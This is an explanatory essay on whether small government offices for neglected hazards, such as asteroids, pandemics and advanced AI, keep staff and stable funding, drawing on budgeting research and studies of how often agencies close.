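# Government offices created to own neglected hazards, and whether they secure stable funding

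## Hazards nobody owned, and the offices created to own them

Since 2016 the United States and the United Kingdom have created small government offices for dangers that no public body had previously treated as its main job: asteroid impacts, pandemics in the years between outbreaks, and accidents with advanced AI. These offices have fared very differently. The White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy had 15 to 20 people in 2024. One of its former leaders wrote in Think Global Health that all of them had left by the end of June 2025. The office stayed empty until July 2026, when the administration gave it a single official, as the Washington news site NOTUS reported in *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. Yet the law that requires the office, *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* in the U.S. Code, was still in force in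 May 2026.

An office, then, can exist in law while nobody works in it. A new office may secure staff, influence and stable funding, meaning money that keeps roughly its real value from year to year and across changes of government. Or it may be something the next administration can cut, empty or give a different job.

### Orphaned hazards

An orphaned hazard is a danger that is no government body's main responsibility and for which nobody routinely requests money. A severe hazard is not necessarily orphaned. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2012) uses "catastrophic risks" for hazards that kill many people or destroy a great deal of property, and many of these have an owner, meaning a body that is responsible for the hazard and for requesting money to deal with it. For example, nuclear reactors have a regulator, and floods have engineers, insurers and relief agencies.

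Rarity is a major reason some hazards have no office responsible for them. In February 2013 an asteroid 18 metres across exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia, destroyed buildings and injured more than 1,000 people. Larger impacts are even rarer, and an official can spend a whole career without seeing one. A politician who funds protection will probably leave office long before anyone can tell whether the money helped.

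The victims are also spread out and unknown in advance. Astronomers found the asteroid 2020 LD, an estimated 50 to 200 metres across, only after it had passed inside the Moon's orbit in June 2020. Had it hit, it would have levelled buildings more than 20 kilometres from the crater, according to *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), an audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General. People who live beside a river know they could be flooded, so they can form a constituency, an organised group that gains from an office's work or spending and will fight for it. The future victims of an asteroid or a pandemic cannot, because nobody knows who they will be. Six in ten Americans told the Pew Research Center in 2023 that watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, but that kind of support is weaker than a group that lobbies a budget committee.

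Finally, responsibility for the problem is divided among agencies. The US national strategy on asteroids, issued in 2023, assigns roles to seventeen federal bodies, from the Space Force to the Federal Communications Commission. Roberts, in *Private Choices, Public Harms*, describes the same problem in American disaster management generally, where many organisations share the work and the proper role of the federal government is unclear. Each body's part is minor compared with its main work, so each can reasonably leave the whole problem to others.

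A hazard can be partly owned, as pandemics were. Several offices were each responsible for part of the problem, but none was responsible for all of it. Since 2006 the Department of Health and Human Services has had an assistant secretary for public health emergencies of every kind. But that official answers to the head of one department, and a pandemic also involves the military, the borders, schools and foreign governments.

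A hazard can lack an owner, money or knowledge, and these are separate problems. Before 2023, advanced AI lacked an owner. Companies and universities had money and people who could test AI models for dangerous abilities, but no official in Washington or London had that as a main duty. The search for asteroids had an owner, NASA, but too little money. In 2005 Congress set NASA the goal of finding, by 2020, 90 percent of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across. Engineers knew that an infrared telescope in space would speed up the search, but NASA committed funding to build one only in fiscal year 2023, and by April 2025 it had found about 45 percent of the objects. Lack of knowledge was the problem in July 2019, when astronomers discovered the asteroid 2019 OK on the day it flew past, well inside the Moon's orbit. An office was in place and surveys were running, but nobody had known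 the object was there, so neither an owner nor a larger budget would have helped at that point.

Creating an office cures the lack of an owner more or less by definition. Whether it cures the other two is an empirical matter.

### The three cases

NASA set up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016, after its auditors found that one program executive was running a loosely structured collection of asteroid searches. The office sits inside the Planetary Science Division of NASA's science directorate. It funds telescope surveys, research and space missions, including the 2022 test in which a spacecraft struck an asteroid and changed its orbit. When an object wider than 10 metres has at least a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth, the office supplies the warnings that NASA sends to the White House, Congress and other agencies. It works with those agencies by agreement and cannot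 give them orders. It also doesn't regulate anyone, so it probably faces less opposition.

Congress created an office for pandemics in December 2022 through the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which the Congressional Research Service's *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)* calls the first set of cross-cutting reforms to pandemic policy after COVID-19 began. The office opened in July 2023 inside the Executive Office of the President, the group of staffs that serve the president directly, and took over the duties of the White House's COVID-19 and mpox teams, as the American Hospital Association noted in *White House creates pandemic preparedness office* (2023). Under the U.S. Code, its director advises the president, gives departments "strategic direction" and leads a working group drawn from them. The director may hire up to 25 people and borrow more if their departments agree.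 The statute gives the office no power to regulate or make grants. Congress "authorized" other departments to supply the information the director needs but did not require them to.

The US and UK governments both founded institutes in 2023 to address serious harm from advanced AI systems that malfunction, escape their operators' control or help someone do damage. The US AI institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Since autumn 2026, NIST has called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests AI systems under voluntary agreements with their developers and helps to write guidelines, but it has no power to stop a release or make a company hand over a model. NIST's examples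 of the risks it concentrates on are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These are closer to misuse than to accidents, so part of the hazard may still lack an American owner. The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It also tests models, and it pays for research, but it has no power to regulate.

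### How money reaches an office

In the United States, the process starts more than a year before anyone spends any money. The office asks its host agency for funding, the host agency asks the White House budget office, and the president sends Congress a budget request, the proposed spending for the coming fiscal year (October to September). Hazards without an office drop out at this stage because nobody requests money for them, and those with an office can drop out too, since a small office has to compete with its host's other projects before any outsider sees a figure. NASA's asteroid office operates without some of the procedures that the agency's science directorate requires of its standard programs. That lets the office act quickly but makes it harder to argue for resources, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Assessing NASA's Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous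 Asteroids and Comets*. The president may also propose ending a project. The 2026 request would have cancelled a mission to study Apophis, an asteroid that will pass within 20,000 miles of Earth in April 2029. Congress may provide more or less than the president requests.

Authorization is the law that creates a body or permits spending on it. It provides no money, though people often mistake it for funding. The 2005 asteroid goal was an authorization, and the telescope that could meet it was delayed for most of two decades. The section of law behind the pandemic office is also an authorization, and it specifies no amount. Congress regularly funds bodies whose authorization has expired, so it does not treat this step as strictly necessary.

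An appropriation is the law that provides money, usually for one fiscal year. An office may have its own budget line, a separately named amount that people can see, defend or cut, or it may depend on its host for a share of a larger sum. In the second case, the office can get less even when Congress grants the host's full request. Appropriations tend to come late. When Congress has not finished by 1 October, it usually passes a stopgap that holds agencies near the previous year's rate and generally bars them from starting anything new. Without a stopgap, much of the government shuts down.

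After Congress appropriates money, the executive still has to spend it. The executive can withhold the money, a practice called impoundment. A 1974 law restricts impoundment, but disputes over it continue. Because most money for running an office expires on 30 September, a long enough delay has the same effect as a cut. Money can also go unspent if the people who review proposals and sign contracts have left.

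In the United Kingdom, the Treasury uses a spending review to set departments' budgets for several years, and each department then divides the money among its offices. An office therefore does not have to fight in the legislature each year over whether it will have a budget, though ministers can still change its share during that period.

### Four measures of an office's condition

Because funding can fail at many points, no single figure shows whether an office is healthy. Money, staff, powers and output together cover most of what matters.

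Funding here means what an office can spend after inflation, which may differ from what the president requested or Congress appropriated. Staff size is also hard to measure. NOTUS put the pandemic office at 15 employees at its 2024 peak, CNN's Goodman gave about 20, its former leader wrote in Think Global Health of more than 20, and Time counted 18 in January 2025. Some of these tallies may include people on loan from other departments. The asteroid office has averaged about 4.5 full-time equivalents since 2016, spread over seven or eight people, most of them part-time. By May 2025 it had one full-time civil servant, so its staff could reasonably be counted as one or eight.

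Powers are what the law or the host allows an office to do. They tend to change slowly, and they can remain after everyone able to use them has left, as happened at the pandemic office. Output is what the office produces, and it is easiest to judge when it can be counted. For example, NASA had found 24 percent of the estimated number of large near-Earth objects in September 2014 and 45 percent in April 2025, with a single full-time civil servant in charge at both dates. The output of a coordinating office is much harder to judge. The pandemic office wrote a playbook for outbreaks and mapped federal spending on vaccines, drugs and tests, but other departments do most of the work that would show whether these helped. An office's work may also continue elsewhere in government. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* points out that the Trump administration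 moved pandemic work into the National Security Council, and warns against reading every reorganisation as a decline in preparedness, though it also criticises the staff cuts. The condition of an office is only a partial guide to the condition of its hazard.

The measures can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose a geological agency hosts a Supervolcano Office with its own $20 million budget line. Universities that run ground sensors under long contracts receive $15 million, twenty staff who read the data and publish hazard maps are paid $4 million, and $1 million covers everything else. A new administration dislikes the office but wants to avoid a fight with Congress, so it leaves the budget line alone and does not replace staff who quit.

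| | Year one | Year three |
|---|---|---|
| Money appropriated | $20 million | $20 million |
| Staff | 20 | 4 |
| Powers | May fund sensors and issue warnings | The same |
| Output | Sensor data, six hazard maps | Sensor data, no maps |

This is hollowing out: leaving an office in existence while removing its staff, leadership or functions. The sensors still record tremors, but nobody interprets them. The budget tables don't show the change because they still list $20 million for the office. It now spends at most $16.8 million, since the other $3.2 million is for the salaries of vacant positions. At 3 percent inflation, the full $20 million would also buy only what about $18.9 million bought two years earlier.

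An office's output can also rise in the year its budget is cut. Suppose Congress halves the budget in year three, but all the staff stay and sensors ordered in year one come into service. Output falls only later, when the old sensors break and the office cannot afford new ones. For an office that buys telescopes or laboratories, this year's results mostly reflect money from several years ago, so output is often the last of the four measures to show damage.

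## The argument that an owner brings stable money

People who argue for creating an office usually predict that once a hazard has an owner, it will get funding and keep it. This prediction depends on four premises.

1. Without an owner, nobody asks for money to deal with the hazard.
2. An owner's requests succeed more often than requests scattered across many agencies.
3. Money, once granted, tends to continue.
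4. The money reduces the hazard.

If the first three claims are true, the office gets stable funding. The fourth could still be false, since an office could receive $20 million a year for decades without reducing the danger. All four describe tendencies, so the success or collapse of one office can't prove or disprove any of them.

### Asking for money and getting it

The claim that nobody requests money for a hazard without an owner follows almost directly from a budget process that begins with requests. Yet unowned hazards do get money, usually after they have done harm. Congress can pass supplemental appropriations, which are spending laws outside the regular yearly bills, and it often uses them for emergencies. In *Incrementalism in Appropriations*, Anderson and Harbridge reconstructed US appropriations from 1955 to 2002. They found that supplemental laws supplied an average of 16 percent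 of domestic discretionary spending, the non-defence spending that Congress sets each year, and more than 40 percent in several years. Not all of that money paid for disasters, but it shows how much can bypass the regular process. So the claim probably holds only in years when the hazard does no harm.

An owner can be expected to do better at getting funding approved because somebody's job depends on it. Suppose five agencies each spend $4 million on a hazard out of budgets of several billion dollars. When money is short, each will give up its $4 million early, because the hazard is peripheral to its work. If one office had the same $20 million, its director would defend the money and its staff could answer a committee's questions.

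But a single office's money is also easier to find and cut. Ending a $20 million office can take one decision, rather than the five needed to end five scattered programs. A competent request from an expert owner may also achieve little by itself. In January 2005 California's Department of Water Resources published a warning about the levees of the Central Valley, which experts called a "ticking time bomb". *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) recounts that large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006 California's voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, with 64 percent in favour.

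### Last year's figure as the starting point

In *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the classic reason to expect funding to continue. He treated budgeting as a political process more than an economic one, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *Aaron Wildavsky*. Nobody has time to judge every program afresh each year, so officials and legislators accept last year's figure and argue about a small change to it. *Public Budgeting*, a set of UNCW lecture notes, explains two terms that go with this account. The "base" is the amount that everyone expects to carry over. The "fair share" is an agency's expectation that its budget will rise or fall roughly in line with everyone else's. If an office has $10 million and its host agency's budget grows by 3 percent, the office expects about $10.3 million without having to justify the first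 $10 million again. A new office's main difficulty would then be getting into the base.

Wildavsky's account is dated. Collender (2000), who had studied under him, wrote in *Budget Battles* that the procedures in Wildavsky's book had "only a passing relation" to how the president and Congress then made budgets. Wildavsky himself had seen the habit weaken. In *The annual expenditure increment* (1973), he argued that a president could get away with impounding money, despite Congress's power of the purse, because Congress was losing faith in its own appropriations process. He also linked small budget changes to consensus among the people who make the budget and large ones to disagreement, so the base carries over only while enough of them agree that it should.

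Anderson and Harbridge's data fit Wildavsky's argument poorly for small offices. The smallest items they studied include the amount for International Forestry within the national forests' budget, which is about the scale of a new hazard office. Of the 17,468 yearly changes they measured in such items, adjusted for inflation, about 53 percent were larger than 10 percent, and 24 percent were larger than 50 percent. Whole agencies were steadier, with 47 percent of changes above 10 percent and 13 percent above 50 percent, because a cut to one program often offset a rise in another. These figures include both rises and cuts, so they show volatility, not decline. The smallest items became somewhat more stable after 1980, though nearly half still changed by more than 10 percent in a typical year.

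When the House, the Senate or the presidency changed party, the spread of funding changes among the smallest items was about 30 percent wider. The estimated effect for whole agencies was about the same size but too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the study does not show that agencies are unaffected.

Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, offer a way to reconcile the two pictures. They describe long periods in which policy barely changes, broken by sudden shifts in which governments create new programs and end old ones. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* attributes both to the fact that governments, like people, can attend to only a few things at a time. An office for a neglected hazard is typically created during one of these shifts. Afterwards inattention may protect it, because cutting a small program is hardly worth anyone's trouble, but the office is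 at risk in the next shift, which may be led by people who want to close it.

### When attention fades

In a 1972 essay on environmental policy, the American economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem rises and falls. *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces the essay at length. At first, experts worry about a problem that the public ignores. A dramatic event then alarms the public and makes people confident that the government can fix the problem quickly. People gradually learn that a real solution would be expensive and would take benefits away from some group. They become discouraged or bored, a newer issue arrives, and interest in the original problem revives only occasionally.

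Downs's cycle seems to work against stable funding, but he thought that institutions created at its peak "almost always persist", and that a problem would get more attention after the cycle than before it. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, founded for President Johnson's War on Poverty, which still existed in 1972 but had far less money than it needed to reduce poverty decisively. A successor agency replaced it in 1975 and closed in 1981. At best, Downs's argument suggests that an office will survive on a small budget.

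Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested Downs's idea on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the areas where the paper could compare the years before and after the peak, activity was on average 66 percent higher afterwards, as Downs had predicted. It also compared the peaks with Gallup polls on the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve areas, organisational change peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four it peaked in the decade after. If governments found offices when concern is near its height, the founding budget may be unusually generous and a poor guide to later funding.

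Peters and Hogwood counted reorganisations rather than dollars, so their result is only indirect evidence about funding. It does show that an owner seldom keeps its original form. In their data, replacements outnumbered abolitions by about three to one, and they note that governments often later rearranged bodies they had created in haste.

Specialists in global health describe a related pattern, the cycle of panic and neglect. Governments spend heavily while an outbreak is killing people, let staff and stockpiles run down once it ends, and then start again with the next one. In Downs's account, people lose interest as they learn what a solution costs, while in global health they lose interest because the danger drops out of sight, whether or not they have thought about the cost. An office that prepares for pandemics between outbreaks therefore does nearly all its work in the years of neglect.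 Public concern also fades after natural disasters. In late 2006, about a year after Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The two polls asked different questions, so the real fall was smaller than the gap between those figures, but concern very likely did fall.

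### What voters reward

Elected politicians have less reason to deal with a neglected hazard if voters do not mind the neglect. Healy and Malhotra studied 3,141 US counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they added up federal spending in the three years before each election on disaster relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning. They then tested whether the party holding the White House did better where it had spent more, after allowing for disaster damage, the party's previous vote in the county, lasting differences between counties and the national mood in each election.

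An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly $27,000 of relief for each extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, even when a project started and finished within one presidential term, and large projects won no more support than small ones.

The form of the spending seems to explain part of the difference. Relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, but not when it went to local governments for jobs such as clearing debris. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data cannot show whether voters would reward a president for a cheque towards storm shutters. These results are discouraging for an office that pays for telescopes, planning or model tests, since none of its money goes directly to voters.

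Federal spending is consistent with these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Relief per person rose from $5.00 before the 1988 election to $68.18 before the 2004 election. Over the same period, preparedness spending per person fell from $1.41 to $0.53, excluding fire department grants that mostly concerned terrorism.

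It is debatable how much voters are to blame for this. *Learning about Voter Rationality* presents a theoretical model in which events outside a politician's control, such as natural disasters, change what voters can learn about that politician. Perfectly rational voters may therefore vote differently after a disaster, so a shift in votes does not by itself prove that they are irrational. This is a good argument against calling voters "myopic", as Healy and Malhotra do in their title, but it does less to weaken their conclusion about incentives. A president who gains nothing from preparedness has the same weak reason to fund it whether voters are foolish or merely uninformed.

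The study's one hopeful exception is Project Impact, a program that FEMA, the federal disaster agency, ran in the late 1990s. It gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and brought local businesses and officials into the planning. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in vote share for the Democrats, who held the White House, was 1.9 percent better in the counties that took part than in other counties. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since those counties may have differed in other ways. Despite its popularity, the Bush administration cancelled Project Impact in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle whose damage the program had reportedly helped to limit.

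### What a dollar of preparedness saves

The best evidence that money reduces the hazard comes from the same study. Healy and Malhotra compared each county's disaster damage with its preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. A 1 percent rise in spending, or $6.7 million, went with a fall in damage of about 0.105 percent. Damage in the later cycles averaged $47 billion, so that fall was worth about $49.4 million, a saving of $7.37 per dollar within a single four-year cycle. Because levees and plans last beyond one cycle, Healy and Malhotra put the total saving at about $15 per dollar, assuming 4 percent annual interest and 6 percent annual wear. Relief spending did not reduce later damage.

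The estimate's statistical margin of error allows a one-cycle saving of anything from about $1.60 to $13. The estimate is also an average, and Healy and Malhotra warn that the next project would probably save less than earlier ones because governments tend to do the most urgent work first. Orphaned hazards may be an exception, since the best projects should still be available where nobody has done the urgent work yet.

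The figure may not apply to asteroids or AI, because much of the spending in the study went on construction against storms and floods, which arrive every year and leave a record of damage. Finding an asteroid saves lives only if someone can then deflect it or evacuate the area. A pandemic playbook helps only if other departments follow it, and a test of an AI model helps only if somebody acts on the result. An office can therefore have stable, well-managed funding and still do little to reduce the danger.

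### Who gains and who pays

Voters are only one source of political support. James Q. Wilson, another American political scientist, classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many, and expected each combination to produce its own kind of politics. Stanford GSB's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001) gives the usual names, and Gustavsson's *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (1980) explains the reasoning behind them.

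| | Benefits to a few | Benefits to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs to a few** | Interest-group politics: organised rivals bargain and keep renegotiating | Entrepreneurial politics: a politician wins publicity by attacking an evil, against organised opposition |
| **Costs to many** | Client politics: the beneficiaries quietly secure what they want | Majoritarian politics: little conflict and little organised interest |

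Asteroid defence is a case of majoritarian politics, because taxpayers share a small cost and everyone on Earth shares the protection. Gustavsson compares it to insurance and sees no reason for it to become a political issue unless ideology about the role of government makes it one. NASA's asteroid office is therefore likely to have few opponents and few champions, and to depend heavily on NASA's goodwill. Telescopes and spacecraft fall under client politics because they bring contracts to particular companies and laboratories. Client politics has long sustained federal spending on rivers and harbours, so money for missions will probably grow more easily than money for the office's own staff.

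The White House pandemic office is harder to classify. Its benefits are widely spread, and its staff cost taxpayers almost nothing. But its director is supposed to give other departments strategic direction, so each of them has to give up some control, and outbreak measures such as closures hurt particular businesses and schools. This makes it closer to entrepreneurial politics, where a policy needs a champion who can keep it in the news. Champions tend to move on when an outbreak ends, while those who lost out remember their losses. Vaccine makers gain from preparedness spending, but other departments sign their contracts, so the companies have little reason to fight for a small coordinating staff. Of all the offices, this one should find it hardest to keep its funding.

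Whether an AI institute's funding is stable depends on what the institute does. A power to block the release of dangerous models would benefit the public but impose large costs on a handful of developers, who would probably fight it. Voluntary testing costs developers little and may help them find weaknesses in their products. They could then become political supporters of the US AI institute, which would protect its budget but pull its work towards whatever they find useful. Wilson would have warned against assuming that this will happen. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he sent students to study regulatory agencies in the late 1970s because he thought popular theories of "capture", in which an industry takes over its regulator, were misguided. The UK AI Security Institute faces similar incentives, but many of the leading developers are American, so less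 of the cost would fall on companies that British ministers need to please.

Gustavsson found a weakness in Wilson's scheme, which does not settle whether to measure costs and benefits against a world without the policy or against the situation today. The benefits of an asteroid office are thinly spread when compared with a world that never had one, but closing an existing office would immediately hurt the particular observatories and research groups that live on its grants. An office can therefore acquire a constituency by paying people for several years. An office that only coordinates may never acquire one, because it pays nobody outside government.

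### An owner as an excuse

An owner could also make matters worse. Officials in other departments who need savings can drop related work and point to the new office, and legislators who voted to create it may feel that they have dealt with the problem. If the office has few staff and no power over other departments, total effort could fall. The public would be unlikely to notice, since few people can tell good preparation from bad until disaster strikes.

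New Orleans had a flood protection program for forty years without the protection it was meant to provide. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's flood defences. The completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. Throughout that period, anyone who asked could have learned that the government was working on the problem. It is uncertain how far that weak assurance made residents or other agencies complacent.

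An owner with several hazards can also neglect one of them for another. Spending on natural-disaster preparedness fell before the 2004 election as the federal government turned its attention to terrorism, and Healy and Malhotra think that shift explains the fall. Yet overall preparedness spending, including the firefighting grants, more than doubled between the 2000 and 2004 cycles, from $1.75 to $3.55 per person.

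The loosely run asteroid searches before 2016 suggest that shared responsibility did worse than having an owner, even if an owner lets other agencies do less. With advanced AI, hardly any agency was doing work that a new institute could give it an excuse to drop. The objection has more force for pandemics, where the health department already had people and money for emergencies. Even there, an owner need not replace the others. The national asteroid strategy gives other federal bodies written tasks, which makes it harder for any of them to claim that the whole problem belongs to NASA. Still, evidence that sharing failed does not show that an owner succeeds. That would require a record of what the other agencies spent before and after the office opened.

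### What would count as evidence

Each premise implies something that an observer could check.

| Premise | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks without an owner | Requests for the hazard begin or jump after the office opens | Spending was already rising at the same rate |
| An owner's requests succeed more often | The host agency and Congress grant most of what the office asks for | The host cuts the request before Congress sees it, or the office wins money only after a disaster |
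| Money tends to continue | Real spending holds up through quiet years and a change of party | Spending drops when attention moves on or a new administration arrives |
| Money reduces the hazard | Measurable protection improves faster than before | Protection improves no faster, or other agencies cut their own work by as much |

Timing complicates all of these. Governments tend to create offices when concern is high and funding is already available, so a budget that rises in an office's first years may be due more to that concern than to the office. Stronger evidence would be that a hazard that caused equal concern, but had no office to own it, lost its funding sooner.

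A budget that stays level for a year or two is also weak evidence. In Anderson and Harbridge's data, 47 percent of yearly changes in the smallest budget items were within 10 percent. If each year were independent, about one item in ten would stay within that range three years in a row by chance. The true share is probably higher, since some programs are steadier than others. Three level years under the administration that founded an office therefore prove little. A budget that stayed level for three years after that administration's opponents took power, with no recent disaster in the news, would be much better evidence of stable funding, and a steep cut under the party that created the office would be much better evidence against it.

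## How long government offices last

An office that closes stops receiving money, so closure rates limit how many offices could have stable funding. Political scientists have counted closures among hundreds of American and British public bodies, and two of the best-known counts seem to conflict. About 15 percent of US agencies closed over fifty years in one count, and 59 percent closed over about the same length of time in the other.

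### What counts as a closure

The lower figure comes from *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), by the American political scientist Herbert Kaufman. He checked which of the agencies inside executive departments in 1923 still existed in 1973. About 15 percent had gone, according to Lewis's summary in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004). Kaufman's data for the two years combined show 27 closures among 421 agencies, or 6 percent, but that understates the closure rate. About 240 of the agencies were in the data only because they were open in 1973, so they could not have counted as closed.

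The higher figure comes from *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002), which followed 426 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997. The political scientist David Lewis took them from the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory with an appendix of bodies that have ended since 1933, and left out purely advisory bodies. He counted an agency as closed if it vanished with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. He did not count an agency as closed if it only changed its name or moved whole into a larger agency. By the end of 1997, 251 of the agencies, or 59 percent, had closed. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59 percent, but the abstract of Lewis's article gives 62 percent.

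This definition covers very different events. In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress abolished the Bureau of Mines, including its staff positions and most of its work. It also ended the National Biological Service, but most of that agency's people and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. Both count as closures under Lewis's definition. So do four narcotics agencies that the government shut when it created the Drug Enforcement Administration, although that change gave people who wanted tougher drug enforcement more of it. Lewis did not try to separate friendly closures like these from hostile ones.

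In *Credibility and agency termination under parliamentarism*, Greasley and Hanretty studied 723 British public bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008, and recorded 420 closures. They counted mergers and replacements as closures because a new body has to earn its reputation from scratch. When the Horticultural Development Council took over the work of the Apple and Pear Research Council in 2003, they recorded the Research Council as closed and the Development Council as surviving.

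The US AI institute has changed its name twice without leaving NIST. Under Lewis's definition it is one surviving agency, but Greasley and Hanretty's argument about reputation would support treating each new name as a break.

In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) studied federal programs instead of agencies. Programs are more relevant to the question of funding, because Congress can end a program while the agency that ran it continues. Berry and his colleagues found that restructurings and terminations are both common and that programs' appropriations change significantly over time.

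### From a survival share to a yearly rate

The share of offices that closed over fifty years cannot be compared directly with the share that closed over a mixture of shorter periods. A yearly closing rate allows a fairer comparison. If the same fraction *q* of open offices closes every year, the share still open after fifty years is (1 − *q*)^50. In Kaufman's 1923 group that share was 85 percent, so 1 − *q* is the fiftieth root of 0.85, about 0.9968, and *q* is about 0.3 percent a year.

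Lewis's agencies began in different years, so their closure rate has to be calculated differently, by dividing the number of closures by the combined years that all the agencies were observed. His data contain 251 closures over 6,550 agency-years, or about 3.8 percent a year. The same calculation for the British bodies, over 5,713 agency-years, gives more than 7 percent.

| Count | Bodies | Share closed | Yearly rate | Open after ten years at that rate |
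|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | US departmental agencies open in 1923, checked in 1973 | About 15% | 0.32% | 97% |
| Lewis | 426 US agencies created 1946–97 | 59% | 3.83% | 68% |
| Greasley and Hanretty | 723 UK arm's-length bodies, 1985–2008 | 58% | 7.35% | 47% |

The two American rates differ by a factor of about twelve. Much of the gap comes from Kaufman's method of comparing two snapshots. If Congress created ten agencies in 1930 and closed six of them by 1970, the 1923 snapshot would contain none of the ten and the 1973 snapshot would contain only the four survivors, so the six closures would never enter the data. The agencies in the 1923 snapshot had already outlived any that began alongside them and closed early. Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside executive departments, which may be safer than independent ones.

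The definition of closure probably explains much of the rest. If Lewis's 251 closures followed Peters and Hogwood's ratio of about three replacements to one abolition, about 63 would be outright abolitions, or 15 percent of his agencies. That is roughly 1 percent a year, still three times Kaufman's rate. The calculation is crude, since the two data sets define replacement differently, but it suggests that an American agency's functions are much more likely to survive than its name and structure. Lewis likewise observes that the federal government rarely gives up an activity it has begun.

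The British rate is higher partly because Greasley and Hanretty used a broader definition of closure and partly because nearly half of their observations are of advisory bodies, which Lewis excluded. The table therefore does not show that British government is twice as unstable.

### The dangerous years

The rates above are based on the assumption that an office faces the same risk every year, which is unlikely. In a book published before his essay on public attention, Downs argued that an agency is most at risk just after its creation and becomes safer as it gains allies. Theories of agency design suggest that the risk instead grows over time, because the politicians who set up an agency protect it at first but later lose power.

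Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed a third pattern, in which the risk of closure begins near zero, rises to a peak, and then falls. Politicians learn about most agencies only when something goes wrong, which is rare. Because closing an agency is expensive and almost impossible to undo, a sensible politician does not act on the first failure. In their mathematical model, a politician closes an agency when its accumulated failures, measured against those expected of an average agency, exceed the cost of closing it plus an extra amount for the value of waiting to learn more. The risk should therefore start near zero because there is nothing yet to learn from, rise as failures accumulate, and fall once the worst agencies have been closed.

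They tested this on 398 of Lewis's agencies, after removing the temporary ones and a few that did not belong. Of these, 227 had closed. The yearly risk of closing rose to a peak at about age five and then declined unevenly, although in some of their models the peak came as late as age twelve. The pattern remained after they allowed for changes of party, which might have explained it because a new party tends to reach power a few years after an agency opens.

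If neglected-hazard offices follow the same curve, the pandemic office and the AI institutes, which all opened in 2023, are now entering their riskiest years. NASA's asteroid office is nearly eleven years old and has probably passed the peak risk. This inference is loose because the *Government Manual* leaves out small offices. Lewis's list covers departments, bureaus and large offices, and the asteroid office would probably have been too small to appear on it.

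### Statutes and executive orders

How an agency was created is among the best predictors of how long it lasts. In Lewis's 2002 data, agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to close in a given year as those the executive created by itself. Carpenter and Lewis split the second group into agencies created by executive order and agencies created by a department's own order. Agencies created by statute had about a 65 percent lower risk of closure than those created by executive order, and agencies created by departmental order had about a third lower risk. NASA created its asteroid office itself, so the office most resembles those created by departmental order.

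A president can end a body that rests on an executive order by issuing another order. Lewis explained in 2004 that opponents of a statutory body have to win over the committees that authorize it, the committees that fund it, majorities in both chambers and the president. Members of the authorizing committees are also natural defenders of a statutory body because they have a stake in a law they wrote.

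Kaufman found no difference in survival between agencies created by statute and other agencies, and the difference that Lewis later found may not come entirely from the statute. Congress probably writes a law mostly when an agency already has broad support, in which case the law is partly a sign of allies who would have protected the agency anyway. Lewis's 2004 study controlled for the type of work an agency does and the politics when it was created. He noted that the ideal control would be the strength of an agency's support among the people it serves, but he had no measure of that.

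Some of the closures in these studies were also made under a presidential power that no longer exists. For most of the period from 1945 to 1983, a president could send Congress a plan to reorganise or abolish agencies, and the plan took effect unless Congress blocked it in time. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that kind of veto unconstitutional, and the president's authority then lapsed. Since then, abolishing a statutory body has required a new law. A statute therefore protects a body from formal closure better than the older data suggest, but a hostile president also has more reason to leave the body open and remove its staff.

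### Protection from the president

A statute is the commonest of several devices that Congress uses to keep an agency out of a president's reach. Lewis's 2004 study tested four others:

- Congress can exclude an agency from presidential reorganisation plans.
- It can let the agency send its budget request to Congress without the usual review by the White House budget office (9 percent of agencies).
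- It can give the agency's leaders fixed terms (14 percent).
- It can require that no single party hold too many of the leading posts (5 percent).

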